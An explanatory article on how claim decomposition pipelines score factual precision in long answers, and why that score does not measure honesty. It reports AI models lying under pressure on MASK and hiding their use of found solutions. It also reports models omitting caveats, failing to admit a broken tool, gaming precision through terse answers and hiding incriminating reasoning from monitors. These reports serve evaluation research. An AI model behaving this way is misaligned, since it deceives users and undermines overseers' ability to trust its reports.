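# How reliable are claim decomposition pipelines for measuring honesty in long answers?

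## What is a claim decomposition pipeline and how does it produce a score?

A claim decomposition pipeline automatically scores the factual accuracy of long texts written by language models. It splits a text into short statements, looks up evidence for each, labels each one supported or unsupported, and reports the supported share. Its main appeal is that it costs less than human checking. In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) paid freelancers about $4 to check a single machine-written biography, typically 110 to 155 words long. They then automated the checking, establishing the form the method still takes. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, August 2026) called it the dominant approach to evaluating the factuality of long answers.

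Developers use the scores to rank models, publish error rates and train new models. How strongly a high score suggests that a model is honest depends on how the pipeline produces the score.

### From whole answers to claims

Most long answers are partly right and partly wrong, so they are hard to grade with a single mark. The same is true of many individual sentences. In the biographies that ChatGPT wrote for Min and colleagues, an average sentence held 4.4 pieces of information, and 40% of sentences mixed supported information with unsupported. A strict grader has to fail all of those mixed sentences. A grader with a third label, "partly supported", has to decide how much support is enough for it, and Min and colleagues expected graders to disagree about that.

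Counting claims gives a text partial credit without adding a third label between "supported" and "unsupported". Min and colleagues compare two biographies, one with two thirds of its claims supported and the other with a tenth. Strict grading of the whole text gives both zero, although a reader would be much better off with the first.

Claim labels also show where in a text the errors occur, which a single grade for the whole answer would hide. Min and colleagues plotted precision against position and found that the later parts of a biography were markedly less accurate than the opening. They suggest that models have seen the facts that usually come first, such as nationality and profession, more often in training, and that an early error tends to lead to later ones.

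### One biography, step by step

Suppose a user asks a model for a biography of Edda Vornholt, a hydrologist invented for this example. The whole answer that the model gives to the prompt is the response:

> Edda Vornholt was a German hydrologist born in Kiel in 1921. She studied at the University of Hamburg, where she wrote a thesis on tidal rivers. In 1958 she designed the flood barrier at Tarnsund, and it won her the Halder Medal. Her work was a lighthouse for younger engineers. She died in 1994.

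The pipeline starts with an extractor, usually a language model prompted with instructions and a few worked examples. The extractor lists the claims in the response, where a claim is a short statement that someone could check on its own. (Many papers call this an "atomic fact" or "subclaim".) The opening sentence about Vornholt yields four claims, about her nationality, profession, place of birth and year of birth. *It's All Training* (2026) gives a real example, in which a sentence describing Scipio Africanus as a Roman general and statesman becomes one claim about him as a general and another about him as a statesman. The lighthouse sentence is a metaphor that no document could confirm, so we assume that this extractor skips it, which leaves ten claims.

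Several of these claims make no sense on their own. "It won her the Halder Medal" is useless as a search query because it doesn't identify "it" or "her". Decontextualization rewrites the claim so that it can be understood alone: "The flood barrier at Tarnsund won Edda Vornholt the Halder Medal." Language models do this well but not perfectly. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026) reports a manual check of 410 extracted claims by two of its authors, who found 13 that still needed their context and one other that misreported the response.

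The next step is retrieval, in which the pipeline searches an evidence source, which may be one encyclopedia article or the whole web, for passages that bear on the claim. In this example, the source is an encyclopedia article on Vornholt. It gives her year of birth as 1923, links the Halder Medal to a textbook she wrote, and contains nothing about her thesis. It matches the response on everything else.

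The verifier, again usually a language model, then reads each claim beside the retrieved passages and labels it.

| Claim | Evidence in the article | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Edda Vornholt was German. | Same | Supported |
| Edda Vornholt was a hydrologist. | Same | Supported |
| Edda Vornholt was born in Kiel. | Same | Supported |
| Edda Vornholt was born in 1921. | Born in 1923 | Unsupported |
| Edda Vornholt studied at the University of Hamburg. | Same | Supported |
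| Edda Vornholt wrote a thesis on tidal rivers. | Nothing | Unsupported |
| Edda Vornholt designed the flood barrier at Tarnsund. | Same | Supported |
| Edda Vornholt designed the Tarnsund barrier in 1958. | Same | Supported |
| The Tarnsund barrier won Edda Vornholt the Halder Medal. | Medal for a textbook | Unsupported |
| Edda Vornholt died in 1994. | Same | Supported |

The article contradicts the claims about the year of birth and the reason for the medal, and it doesn't mention the thesis. All three claims get the same label because the verifier in a standard pipeline uses only two labels. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) also uses two labels in its formal definition of the method.

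### Turning labels into a number

Write T for the number of claims the extractor found and S for the number the verifier marked as supported. Factual precision is the supported share:

P = S/T

For the Vornholt response, P = 7/10 = 0.70. Dividing this way gives every claim the same weight, so her profession counts as much as the year of the barrier. Min and colleagues explicitly assume this equal weighting, and also that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a given claim and that the source does not contradict itself.

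A weakness of precision is that a model can score well by saying very little. A model that answers only "Edda Vornholt was a German hydrologist" makes two claims, gets both right and scores 1.00. In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) trained a small model with each of five published methods for improving factuality. The model trained with one of these methods, FAITH, answered biography prompts in a single short sentence, with an average of 0.6 claims per answer. Its precision on biographies was 0.374, the highest among the five trained models and the untrained one.

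Some measure of recall has to balance this, meaning a measure of how much of a good answer the response contains. Strictly that would require a list of everything a good answer ought to include, and for most prompts nobody has written one. The usual substitute is a target number of supported claims, K:

R = min(1, S/K)

Recall rises with each supported claim until it reaches 1 at K supported claims, then stays there. Evaluators usually set K based on the typical length of the answers they are comparing. With K = 14, the Vornholt response has R = 7/14 = 0.50. The FAITH model, which wrote one-sentence biographies, had a recall of 0.019 with K = 20.

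F1@K combines the two as a harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of its two inputs:

F1@K = 2PR/(P + R), or 0 if S = 0

For the example, this is (2 × 0.70 × 0.50)/(0.70 + 0.50) = 0.58. The one-sentence answer has perfect precision but a recall of only 2/14, so it gets 0.25, and the longer, less accurate biography now scores higher.

When S is no greater than K, the formula simplifies to 2S/(T + K). Each additional claim adds one to the denominator, and a supported claim also adds two to the numerator. In the example, an eleventh claim would raise the score from 0.58 to 0.64 if the article supported it and lower it to 0.56 if not. When S exceeds K, recall stays at 1 and the formula becomes 2S/(T + S), which rises and falls only with precision.

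This version of recall only counts supported claims, so seven about Vornholt's pets would give the same R as seven about her career. Chen and colleagues use "recall" in a stricter sense, to mean whether a response contains the information that a complete answer should have. They point out that research on long answers has paid much less attention to recall in this sense than to precision.

### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

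Most current pipelines derive from three designs. FActScore came out in May 2023. Early in 2024, Jerry Wei and colleagues published SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator) together with LongFact, a collection of 2,280 prompts on 38 topics. *VERISCORE* (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) followed that June.

The pipelines differ first in what they extract. FActScore extracts everything in the text. Min and colleagues built it for biographies, where this does little harm because nearly every sentence states a fact. On the Vornholt response, it would probably add the lighthouse metaphor as an eleventh claim, and since no article supports a metaphor, precision would fall from 0.70 to 0.64. SAFE reuses FActScore's extraction prompt almost unchanged, but adds a step that rewrites vague references and another that removes claims irrelevant to the question.

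VeriScore extracts only claims that can be checked against evidence. Song and colleagues define these as descriptions of a single event or state, with the details, such as time and place, needed to identify it. This excludes opinions, advice and fiction, so GPT-4's biographies yielded about two claims per sentence while its short stories yielded only 0.03. VeriScore would also tend to keep "born in Kiel in 1921" as one claim, where FActScore would split it into two.

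Song and colleagues also dropped SAFE's extra steps. Their extractor receives up to three sentences before the one it is processing and one after, so it can replace "she" with a name during extraction. They ran SAFE's extraction on five texts and found that the relevance check removed 11% of 211 claims, and that more than half of the removed claims were relevant. This gave them a reason to leave the check out, although five texts is a small sample.

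The designs also use different sources of evidence. FActScore checks each claim against Wikipedia, in practice against the article on the person in question. Because the subject is fixed in advance, an unresolved "she" matters little, so FActScore could manage without decontextualization. Min and colleagues are explicit that the result shows whether Wikipedia supports a claim, not whether the claim is true. SAFE and VeriScore use Google Search, which covers far more topics. In SAFE a language model writes the search queries, while VeriScore uses the claim itself as the query and collects the title, link and snippet of up to ten results. The snippets are short, about 20 to 40 tokens (words or pieces of words) according to Wan, Tan and colleagues (2025) in *FaStfact*, whose own pipeline downloads the full pages instead.

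Search snippets often don't contain enough evidence to settle whether a claim is true. Song and colleagues had people label 320 claims using only the evidence that VeriScore retrieves. They found 55% supported, 2.8% contradicted, and the remaining 42% inconclusive. Because contradictions were so rare, the final version of VeriScore groups them with the inconclusive claims as "unsupported". An unsupported claim is therefore usually one that the search results didn't settle, so the number of unsupported claims shouldn't be read as a count of false ones.

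FActScore does not measure recall, and it excludes prompts that the model declined to answer. Min and colleagues knew that this favours cautious and terse models, so they recommended reporting the refusal rate and the average number of claims alongside the score. To account for recall, SAFE introduced F1@K. VeriScore adopted this metric and set K to the median number of claims that the compared models produce in a given domain. A model's VeriScore is its average F1@K over the prompts in that domain.

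FActScore, VeriScore and SAFE are all still in use in 2026, though not equally. *KARLA* (2026) follows the official FActScore protocol on 100 biography prompts and also reports the number of claims, as Min and colleagues advised. *It's All Training* keeps FActScore's procedure but splits the text with a newer model, DeepSeek-V3. VeriScore is the main metric in *Only Say What You Know* (2026), which runs it on GPT-5, and Amatya and colleagues chose it for their comparison of training methods. SAFE is used more for comparison, as in *ElementCheck* (2026), and as the source of the training signal in a method called FactAlign. Researchers also combine parts of different pipelines. *IUQ* (2026) takes 50 prompts from LongFact, SAFE's companion collection, but checks the answers against Wikipedia, as FActScore does, to make the results reproducible. Two papers that both report "a FActScore" may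 therefore have used different models to split the text and to check it, so it is safer to treat each name as a family of related methods.

### What people use the scores for

The original purpose of these pipelines was to compare models. Min and colleagues ranked twelve language models and a set of human-written biographies. Song and colleagues ranked sixteen models on six kinds of prompt. GPT-4o came first on average, but a model's rank on one kind of prompt did not reliably predict its rank on another.

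Companies also publish claim-level results when they release a model. For OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a model named o3 listed the factual claims in each response that were relevant to the prompt. Other instances of o3 with web access then checked the claims in batches of ten, marking each one true, false or unsure. The card reports an error rate instead of precision, so a lower score is better. An August 2026 card for a later model, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), gives both the percentage of claims with a factual error and the percentage of responses with at least one. On three sets of deliberately difficult prompts, GPT-5.6 Sol, the larger of the two new models, had factual error rates roughly 60% lower than its predecessor's. The card makes clear that these are hard cases, so the figures are little guide to how often an ordinary user encounters an error.

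The remaining use of the score is in training, where it shapes the model it measures. Amatya and colleagues describe several methods. In FLAME, developers have the model write several responses to a factual prompt, rank them by S/T, and train the model to prefer the higher-ranked ones. In FactGRPO, the main term of the training reward is S/(1 + T), where the added 1 avoids division by zero when a response contains no claims. Training on the score reinforces whatever raises it, whether or not the answers become more accurate.

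### Reliability and validity

In the social sciences, reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent applications of a procedure give the same result. A claim decomposition pipeline is reliable if two runs on the same response, or two teams working from the same instructions, produce nearly the same claims, labels and score. Researchers usually express this as a coefficient of agreement.

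Validity is how well a procedure measures what its users say it measures. If a developer presents a pipeline's score as a model's factual accuracy, the score is valid to the extent that true claims raise it and false claims lower it.

A pipeline can be perfectly reliable and still return the wrong score. Suppose that the archive of the University of Hamburg holds Vornholt's thesis and that the thesis is about tidal rivers. Eight of the ten claims in the response are then true, so the correct score is 0.80. But a pipeline that always consults the same encyclopedia article, with an extractor and a verifier that always give the same output for the same input, will return 0.70 on every run. Someone would have to check another source to find the error, because rerunning the pipeline would only repeat it.

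Real pipelines can fail in the same way. Song and colleagues built a version of VeriScore from small open models and describe it as deterministic, so repeated runs on the same evidence should agree. But a true claim that the search snippets don't mention gets the same label as a false one. Agreement between runs isn't guaranteed either. When Amatya and colleagues ran VeriScore twice on the same responses, the two runs produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of the responses.

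## Does the share of supported claims measure honesty?

An honest speaker asserts only what they believe, with the confidence they have, and doesn't mislead by leaving things out. Factual precision compares a model's statements with a source, not with the model's beliefs. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates two faults that a false statement can reveal: lying, which is saying something other than what one believes in order to make someone else accept it, and inaccuracy, which is holding a false belief. A model can have either fault without the other.

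### Sincere errors and lucky bluffs

A claim can be true or false, and the model that wrote it may or may not believe it, which gives four kinds of claim. The examples below use claims from the Vornholt biography and invented beliefs for the model that wrote it.

| | True, so ideally "supported" | False, so ideally "unsupported" |
|---|---|---|
| **The model believes it** | Honest and accurate: it has learned that Vornholt was born in Kiel, and says so. | Sincere error: it has learned the wrong year of birth, 1921, and repeats it. |
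| **The model doesn't believe it** | Lucky bluff: it has no idea where she studied, writes "Hamburg", and happens to be right. | Failed bluff or lie: it has no idea why she won the medal and makes up a reason. |

The pipeline labels a claim by whether it is supported, but honesty depends on whether the model believes what it says. Precision therefore mismeasures honesty in two cases. It penalizes a model for a mistaken claim that it believes, and it rewards a model for a claim that it doesn't believe but that happens to be correct. A false claim that the model doesn't believe also lowers the score, but only because the claim is false.

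The bottom row covers both claims the model believes are false and bluffs, which are claims on which it has no view. Ren and colleagues separate the two, and count a model as lying only when it has a consistent belief about the claim. Bluffs are probably the more common problem in an ordinary biography, where nothing pushes the model to deceive.

A little algebra shows how much precision leaves open. Let b be the share of claims that the model believes, a the share of those that are true, and g the share of the remaining claims that are true anyway. With a verifier that makes no mistakes,

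P = ba + (1 − b)g

Suppose P is 0.70 and 30% of bluffs come out true. If 70% of the model's beliefs are true, then b = 1, so every claim was sincere. If 95% are true, then b is 0.62, so nearly four claims in ten were bluffs or lies. A model that knows more also has a higher a, and therefore a higher score, even if it bluffs as often as before.

Ren and colleagues found that, across 27 models, accuracy rose with the amount of computation used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87), while honesty under pressure fell (a correlation of −0.60). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, gives a more recent example of high accuracy alongside lower honesty. On factual questions answered from memory, Mythos 5.1 scored about as well as its predecessor, Mythos 5, and better than every other Claude model, but it did worse than the other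 recent Claude models on the MASK honesty test.

### What happens to a hedge

Suppose the model had written about Vornholt, "I think she was born in 1931, but I am not sure." The encyclopedia article gives 1923. The score depends on how the extractor handles "I think" and "I am not sure".

The decomposer may drop hedging words and pass on "Edda Vornholt was born in 1931." The verifier labels this unsupported, as it would if the model had stated the year flatly. Dropping the hedge removes the only sign that the model was uncertain, a warning that a reader would have acted on. A hedged guess of 1923, the supported year, would likewise have earned the same credit as a confident statement.

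If the extractor keeps the hedge, the verifier has to judge an odd claim. Given "Edda Vornholt may have been born in 1931", it has to decide whether an article that gives her birth year as 1923 supports a statement about what is possible. Given "The writer thinks Edda Vornholt was born in 1931", it has to find evidence about the writer's thoughts in an encyclopedia, and a strict verifier would label that claim unsupported whatever the year. Honesty depends on whether the model really was unsure, and the verifier doesn't check that under either wording.

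The extractor may also treat the whole hedged sentence as an opinion and skip it. If the hedged sentence replaces the 1921 claim in the original response, precision is 7/9, or 0.78, when the extractor skips the sentence, and 7/10, or 0.70, when it drops the hedge and keeps the year. If the model had hedged the correct year, skipping the sentence would still give 0.78, and dropping the hedge would give 8/10, or 0.80. The way the extractor handles hedges can therefore shift the score by eight points without any change in the response.

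Published extractors give little attention to hedges. FActScore takes everything in the text, while VeriScore leaves out opinions and advice. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Factuality on Demand*, asked GPT-4 to break a text into "independent facts", using a one-line prompt that gives no instructions about hedges. The extractor in *AgenticFinBench* (2026), a test of AI systems that answer financial questions, has much fuller instructions. It must skip predictions, opinions, recommendations and disclaimers, but preserve "all material qualifiers" in the claims it keeps. "I am not sure" could count as a disclaimer or as a material qualifier, so two careful readers could treat it differently.

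Part of the problem is that the term "hedge" covers both words that change the fact asserted and words that change only how firmly the speaker asserts it. *An Annotation Scheme for Factuality and its Application to Parliamentary Proceedings* (2025) gives hedges their own label, and one of its examples is "up to" in a sentence about a grant of up to 4,000 shekels. Removing "up to" could turn a true claim into a false one, so an extractor has good reason to keep it inside the claim. "I think" affects only how firmly the claim is asserted, so it would be more useful in a separate field next to the claim.

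Work on medical text shows that this is feasible. *Modeling Clinical Uncertainty in Radiology Reports* (2025) gave a language model each finding with the sentence it came from, and had it extract only the words that expressed uncertainty about that finding. Processing the whole collection cost about $1. The output needed some cleaning, because the model sometimes extracted phrases about a finding's severity or onset. The researchers also removed "difficult to assess", which the model had extracted 11 times, because it had more to do with image quality than with doubt about the finding.

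For Vornholt, this approach would produce the claim "born in 1931" with the hedge "I think, not sure" attached. The verifier could check the year, and a separate analysis could test whether the doubt was genuine. Someone would still have to decide what counts as a hedge. The extraction prompt in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) accepts only phrases that would fit a sentence on any topic, and excludes those that mention historical records. It would probably treat "Historical records suggest she was born in 1931" as unhedged.

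The same problem affects an entire response when a model declines to answer. If a model knows nothing about Vornholt, "I don't know who that is" is the honest answer. It contains no claims about her, so its precision is 0/0, which is undefined. FActScore leaves such prompts out, whereas F1@K is 0, the same score as for a page of fabricated claims. Anthropic's memory test, which uses short questions, gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and -1 for a wrong answer.

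### Tests that compare statements with beliefs

To test honesty directly, an evaluator needs some record of what the model believes. MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) gets this record by questioning the model. Each of its 1,500 examples is about one proposition with a known answer, such as the US poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%. A person writes a "pressure prompt" that gives the model a reason to misstate the answer. The evaluator then uses neutral prompts to ask the model about the same proposition three times, and for yes-or-no propositions asks two more questions about related details. If the neutral answers agree, Ren and colleagues treat them as the model's belief. Another language model reads the responses and records the answer each one gives, and a program compares them. If the answer under pressure contradicts the belief, the example counts as a lie.

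*Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) includes a table of the six forms this pressure takes. They include requests to invent statistics, requests to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods, and situations that push the model to stand by a falsehood it stated earlier. One form needs no neutral questions, because the prompt gives the model the facts and then encourages it to tell the user something else.

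Ren and colleagues ran MASK on 30 models. Ten leading models of early 2025 lied on between 26.6% (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and 63.0% (Grok 2) of examples. No model was openly honest in more than 46% of cases. In cases that were neither lies nor honest answers, the model was evasive or had no stable belief. The headline honesty score is one minus the lying rate, so a model that evaded every question would score 100%.

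The method has its own measurement error. When the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand, their verdicts matched the automated ones 86.4% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o afterwards, with the pressure removed, whether it had told the truth. Its replies matched MASK's verdicts in 83.6% of cases where MASK had classed it as clearly honest or clearly lying.

Intent is a harder problem, because the definition of lying requires it. Ren and colleagues wrote scenarios in which a false answer would plausibly mislead someone, but they didn't check intent case by case. Anthropic attributes the low score for Mythos 5.1 to prompts that told the model to argue, for example, that the moon landing was faked. The model's reasoning identified the claim as false and described the request as "low-harm", and the model wrote the text anyway. Whether that text is a lie or just writing done on request depends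 on who will read it and what they have been told.

MASK needs no extractor, because its designers fix the proposition before the model answers. That also makes it hard to apply to long answers, where nobody knows in advance which facts will come up. For the Vornholt biography, an evaluator would first have to extract the ten claims and then ask the model three to five neutral questions about each, which adds 30 to 50 queries for one short text. Ren and colleagues also restrict the test to explicit falsehoods, so it can't detect a model that misleads by omission.

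### Estimating confidence claim by claim

For long answers, most researchers try to estimate how strongly the model believes each claim. Gong and colleagues do this by showing the model one of its own claims and asking whether it is true or false. They measure the model's confidence as the probability it gives to "True" relative to "False".

Other methods infer confidence from repetition. The evaluator gives the model the same prompt several more times and looks at whether the claim keeps coming back. In the simplest version, which *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* calls a unit-response scorer, the confidence in a claim s is an average over m extra responses y₁ to yₘ:

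c(s) = (1/m) × [η(y₁, s) + … + η(yₘ, s)]

Here η is a number from 0 to 1 for how strongly a response implies the claim. Suppose that of ten more biographies of Vornholt, nine give 1921 as her birth year and two attribute her medal to the Tarnsund barrier. If η is 1 for each biography that makes the claim and 0 for each that doesn't, the confidence is 0.9 for the year and 0.2 for the medal. The encyclopedia contradicts both claims and the pipeline gives them the same label, but the repetitions suggest that the year was a sincere error and the medal a bluff.

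The methods differ in how much they depend on an extractor.

| Method | What stands in for belief | Extractor needed? |
|---|---|---|
| MASK | Answers to neutral questions about a preset proposition | No |
| True-or-false question | Probability of the word "True" | Yes |
| Unit-response | How strongly other responses imply the claim | Yes, for the original response |
| Matched-unit | Similarity to the closest claim in each other response | Yes, for every response |
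| Unit-question | Agreement among repeated answers to a question built from the claim | Yes, for the original response |
| Graph-based | The claim's position in a network of claims and the responses that imply them | Yes, for every response |

The unit-response, matched-unit and unit-question methods can also work on whole sentences, which removes the need for an extractor. But *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* found that scoring claims generally worked better than scoring sentences. It also found that the simple unit-response method, with plain entailment as η, did at least as well as more elaborate claim-level methods. Most methods developed for short answers can't score the claims in a long text without adaptation, according to *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild* (2025). One adaptation it tests is to generate five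 questions from each claim and average the uncertainty of the answers.

Researchers have mostly developed these estimates to find false claims, and they judge a method by how well its confidence scores predict the truth. This aim conflicts with measuring honesty when a model makes a sincere error. If a model firmly but wrongly believes that Vornholt was born in 1921, a perfect error detector would give that claim a low score, while a perfect measure of belief would give it a high one. Repetition can also mislead, because a model with standing instructions to tell a particular lie may repeat it in every response and appear fully confident.

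Gong and colleagues took biographies written by a small model, Mistral-7B, and deleted the claims it was least confident about until the rest reached a target precision when checked against Wikipedia. They then trained the model on the shortened texts. Before training, 3.8% of its biographies reached a precision of 0.9 when it was instructed to include only information it was 90% confident about, compared with 5.5% without that instruction. After training, 12.6% did. With a target of 1.0, the share rose from zero to 23.6%. At least in this small model, an instruction to be cautious was not enough to make the text reflect its confidence.

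Readers see only the confidence that a text expresses. To test calibration, researchers compare that confidence with the truth, so about 70% of the claims that a model calls 70% likely should be true. To test honesty, they must compare the expressed confidence with the model's own confidence. *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* studies this second comparison. A model that writes "certainly" when half its other responses disagree has overstated its confidence, even if the claim is true.

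Precision, the share of claims that are supported, does not measure whether a report signals its uncertainty. Suppose a long report contains 80 flat claims, of which 76 are true, and 20 claims marked "probably", of which 14 are true. Its precision is 0.90. Deleting every "probably" would leave precision at 0.90, but readers would no longer know which 20 claims to double-check. Testing the report's calibration would still require an extractor, which would have to attach each hedge to the right claim.

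### What developers call the result

Developers have not always distinguished honesty from accuracy. Ren and colleagues point to a 2023 document in which Anthropic described its honesty evaluations as tests of whether models provide "accurate and factual information". They consider passing off greater knowledge as greater honesty a form of "safetywashing", which means presenting better capabilities as evidence of safety.

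More recent system cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, mostly use other words. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), for GPT-5.2, reports the percentage of claims with a factual error and the percentage of responses with at least one major error. Both appear under "Hallucinations", which the card describes as testing whether the model can give factually correct responses. A separate section covers deception, which OpenAI defines as a response that "misrepresents its internal reasoning or the actions it took". OpenAI ran automated monitors over the model's written reasoning in a large sample of real conversations and found deception in 1.6% of them. Its list of deception types includes answers that are more confident than the reasoning behind them.

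OpenAI has kept to this division in 2026. Its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) covers hallucinations and alignment in separate chapters. The August update describes its claim-level error rates as rates of "factual hallucinations" and draws no conclusions about honesty from them.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) still has a chapter called "Hallucinations", but the chapter doesn't report a claim-level rate. It uses conversations in which users had flagged a factual error, and gives the share of responses with any error and the share that repeat the flagged one. The card puts tests for deception under alignment. One of them disables the search tool and checks whether the model admits that the tool isn't working. GPT-5.6 Sol failed to admit this ten times as often as Astra.

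Readers can't tell from the name "hallucination rate" how OpenAI calculated it. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, followed the rate through several versions of the launch announcement, where it fell from 4.2% to 2% and then returned to 4.2%. OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points with the exact model version and test set-up. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy complained that the system card gave almost no detail about the internal hallucination test, not even the number of test items.

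Anthropic's September card covers honesty and hallucinations under one heading but reports separate results for each. It measures hallucination with short questions whose answers are graded as correct, incorrect or abstained, and that section has no claim-level score for long answers. For honesty, it uses MASK and a test of whether Claude tells the user when it has found the solution to a coding task in the files. Mythos 5.1 used such a solution without saying so 70.1% of the time. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an independent guide to the card for an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, summarises Anthropic's idea of honesty as a group of properties, including asserting only what one believes, expressing suitable uncertainty and not creating false impressions. Factual precision doesn't measure any of these directly.

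### Can precision stand in for honesty anyway?

There is a reasonable case for using the score as a proxy for honesty. A patient who reads the wrong dose is in the same danger whether the model believed it or made it up, so for many users what matters is fewer false claims. Sources are also easier to check than beliefs, and tests of deception that rely on reading a model's written reasoning may be getting less reliable. OpenAI found that Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its written reasoning and less likely to put incriminating information there.

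High precision is even some evidence of sincerity. In the formula for P, the believed share b is smallest when everything the model believes is true. As long as P is greater than g, this gives a lower limit:

b ≥ (P − g)/(1 − g)

Blind guesses at years, medals and thesis titles are rarely right, so a model that makes many of them can't reach a precision of 0.95. If only a fifth of bluffs come out true, a precision of 0.95 means the model believed at least 94% of its claims.

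The limit is much weaker when guessing is easy. If four fifths of bluffs are true, the same precision guarantees only 75%. Nationalities and professions are easy to guess from a name and a prompt, and a model with broad knowledge will guess better. The inference is therefore least secure for the most capable models, which are likely to have the highest scores. It also applies only to the test conditions, since a biography written on request is little evidence of how the same model would behave if it had a reason to lie.

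The share of supported claims misses dishonesty by omission, because an omitted caveat produces no claim to check. When Anthropic's researchers examined the internal states of an early version of Mythos 5.1, they found cases in which those states appeared to represent a caveat as important, but the model left it out.

The share of supported claims also misses false statements that a model makes about its own work, such as "I checked this figure against the annual report". OpenAI's deception tests check for false reports of this kind because such reports make the model harder for people to supervise. A web search can't show whether the model opened the report, and the extractor in *AgenticFinBench* skips "process narration". A financial answer could have every figure right, misstate how the model got them, and still score 1.00.

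## What does research on human coders say about agreement on units and labels?

Content analysis, a method older than language models, turns newspapers, speeches and interviews into data that researchers can count. Human coders follow written instructions to divide the text into units (unitizing) and give each unit a label (coding). In a claim decomposition pipeline, the extractor does the unitizing and the verifier does the coding, so much of what content analysts learned about checking their coders also applies to these pipelines.

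Researchers test reliability by giving the same text and instructions to two or more coders who work independently. If the coders produce the same data, other coders could probably reproduce it too. Hayes and Krippendorff (2007), in *Answering the Call for a Standard Reliability Measure for Coding Data*, consider this reproducibility the strongest kind of reliability that researchers can feasibly test. Most of the measures they discuss assume that the units are already fixed, an assumption that fails for claims taken from a long answer.

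### Why the units come first

Suppose two coders divide two sentences of the Vornholt biography into units and check each unit against the encyclopedia article. The article doesn't mention the thesis and links the medal to a textbook, but it confirms the rest.

| | Coder A | Coder B |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | She studied at the University of Hamburg: supported | She studied at the University of Hamburg, where she wrote a thesis on tidal rivers: unsupported |
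| Unit 2 | She wrote a thesis on tidal rivers: unsupported | In 1958 she designed the flood barrier at Tarnsund: supported |
| Unit 3 | In 1958 she designed the flood barrier at Tarnsund, and it won her the Halder Medal: unsupported | The barrier won her the Halder Medal: unsupported |

The two coders read the article in exactly the same way and disagree only about where one unit ends and the next begins. Comparing their labels row by row gives one match out of three, which looks like poor agreement. The match in the last row means no more than the mismatches, because the units in that row also differ. Both coders get a factual precision of 1/3, so comparing only their scores would suggest perfect agreement, even though their lists have no units in common.

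In *Coding In-depth Semistructured Interviews*, Campbell, Quincy and colleagues (2013) had trouble dividing 101 interviews about economic policy research into units. The transcripts ran to 20 or 30 pages, and a single paragraph could cover a change in an organization, its causes and its effect on policy. Two coders might apply the same code to overlapping passages, but one might include background sentences that the other left out. Campbell and colleagues concluded that they had to settle the units before they could tell how well the coders distinguished one code from another.

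### Measuring agreement on labels

Once the units are fixed, the simplest measure is raw agreement, the percentage of units that both coders label the same way. Suppose two coders label the same 100 claims. Both choose "supported" for 80 and "unsupported" for 5, and they disagree on the other 15. Their raw agreement is 85%.

That figure is hard to interpret, because coders who paid no attention to the text could also agree often. "Supported" accounts for 175 of the 200 labels here, so two people who handed out labels at random in those proportions would still agree on most claims. Chance-corrected measures take this into account. Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication researcher Klaus Krippendorff, does so by comparing two amounts of disagreement:

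α = 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ

Dₒ is the observed disagreement, and Dₑ is the disagreement expected if the labels were unrelated to the units. Alpha is 1 when coders agree perfectly, 0 when their agreement is at chance level, and negative when they disagree more than chance would predict.

The observed disagreement is 15/100, or 0.15. To find the expected disagreement, imagine putting all 200 labels into a bag and drawing two without replacement. The probability that they differ is

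Dₑ = 2 × (175/200) × (25/199) = 0.22

so α = 1 − 0.15/0.22, which is 0.32 if Dₑ is not rounded first. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives a shortcut for two coders and two labels. It multiplies the number of disagreements by one less than the number of labels, divides by the product of the two label counts, and subtracts the result from 1. Here that is 1 − (199 × 15)/(175 × 25), again 0.32. Random labelling would have produced 78% agreement, so these coders closed only about a third of the gap between 78% and 100%.

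Alpha therefore depends heavily on how often each label occurs. In the next table, raw agreement stays at 85% and only the mix of labels changes.

| Both "supported" | Both "unsupported" | Disagreements | Raw agreement | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 43 | 42 | 15 | 85% | 0.70 |
| 80 | 5 | 15 | 85% | 0.32 |
| 85 | 0 | 15 | 85% | −0.08 |

If a model writes mostly true claims, one label will dominate however careful the coders are, and a few disagreements will be enough to pull alpha down. But the low value still reflects a real weakness in the evidence. In the middle row, at least one coder chose "unsupported" for 20 claims, and they agreed on only 5 of them, so their lists of errors would be very different. In the bottom row, the coders never agreed on an error, so their data provide no evidence that they can recognize one.

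Two coders can report nearly the same share of supported claims (precision) even when alpha is low. If their 15 disagreements split eight to seven, one coder reports a precision of 0.88 and the other 0.87. If one coder is consistently stricter, so that all 15 go in the same direction, the figures are 0.95 and 0.80. Alpha is 0.32 in both cases. It measures agreement on individual claims, so a researcher who cares about the average should also compare the two coders' averages.

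### Kappa and its rivals

Alpha is one of many such measures. A 1988 review by Roel Popping, which Hayes and Krippendorff cite, compared 43 of them for unordered labels alone. The best known is Cohen's kappa, from 1960:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ)/(1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa calculates pₑ from each coder's own label frequencies, whereas alpha calculates chance agreement from both coders' pooled labels.

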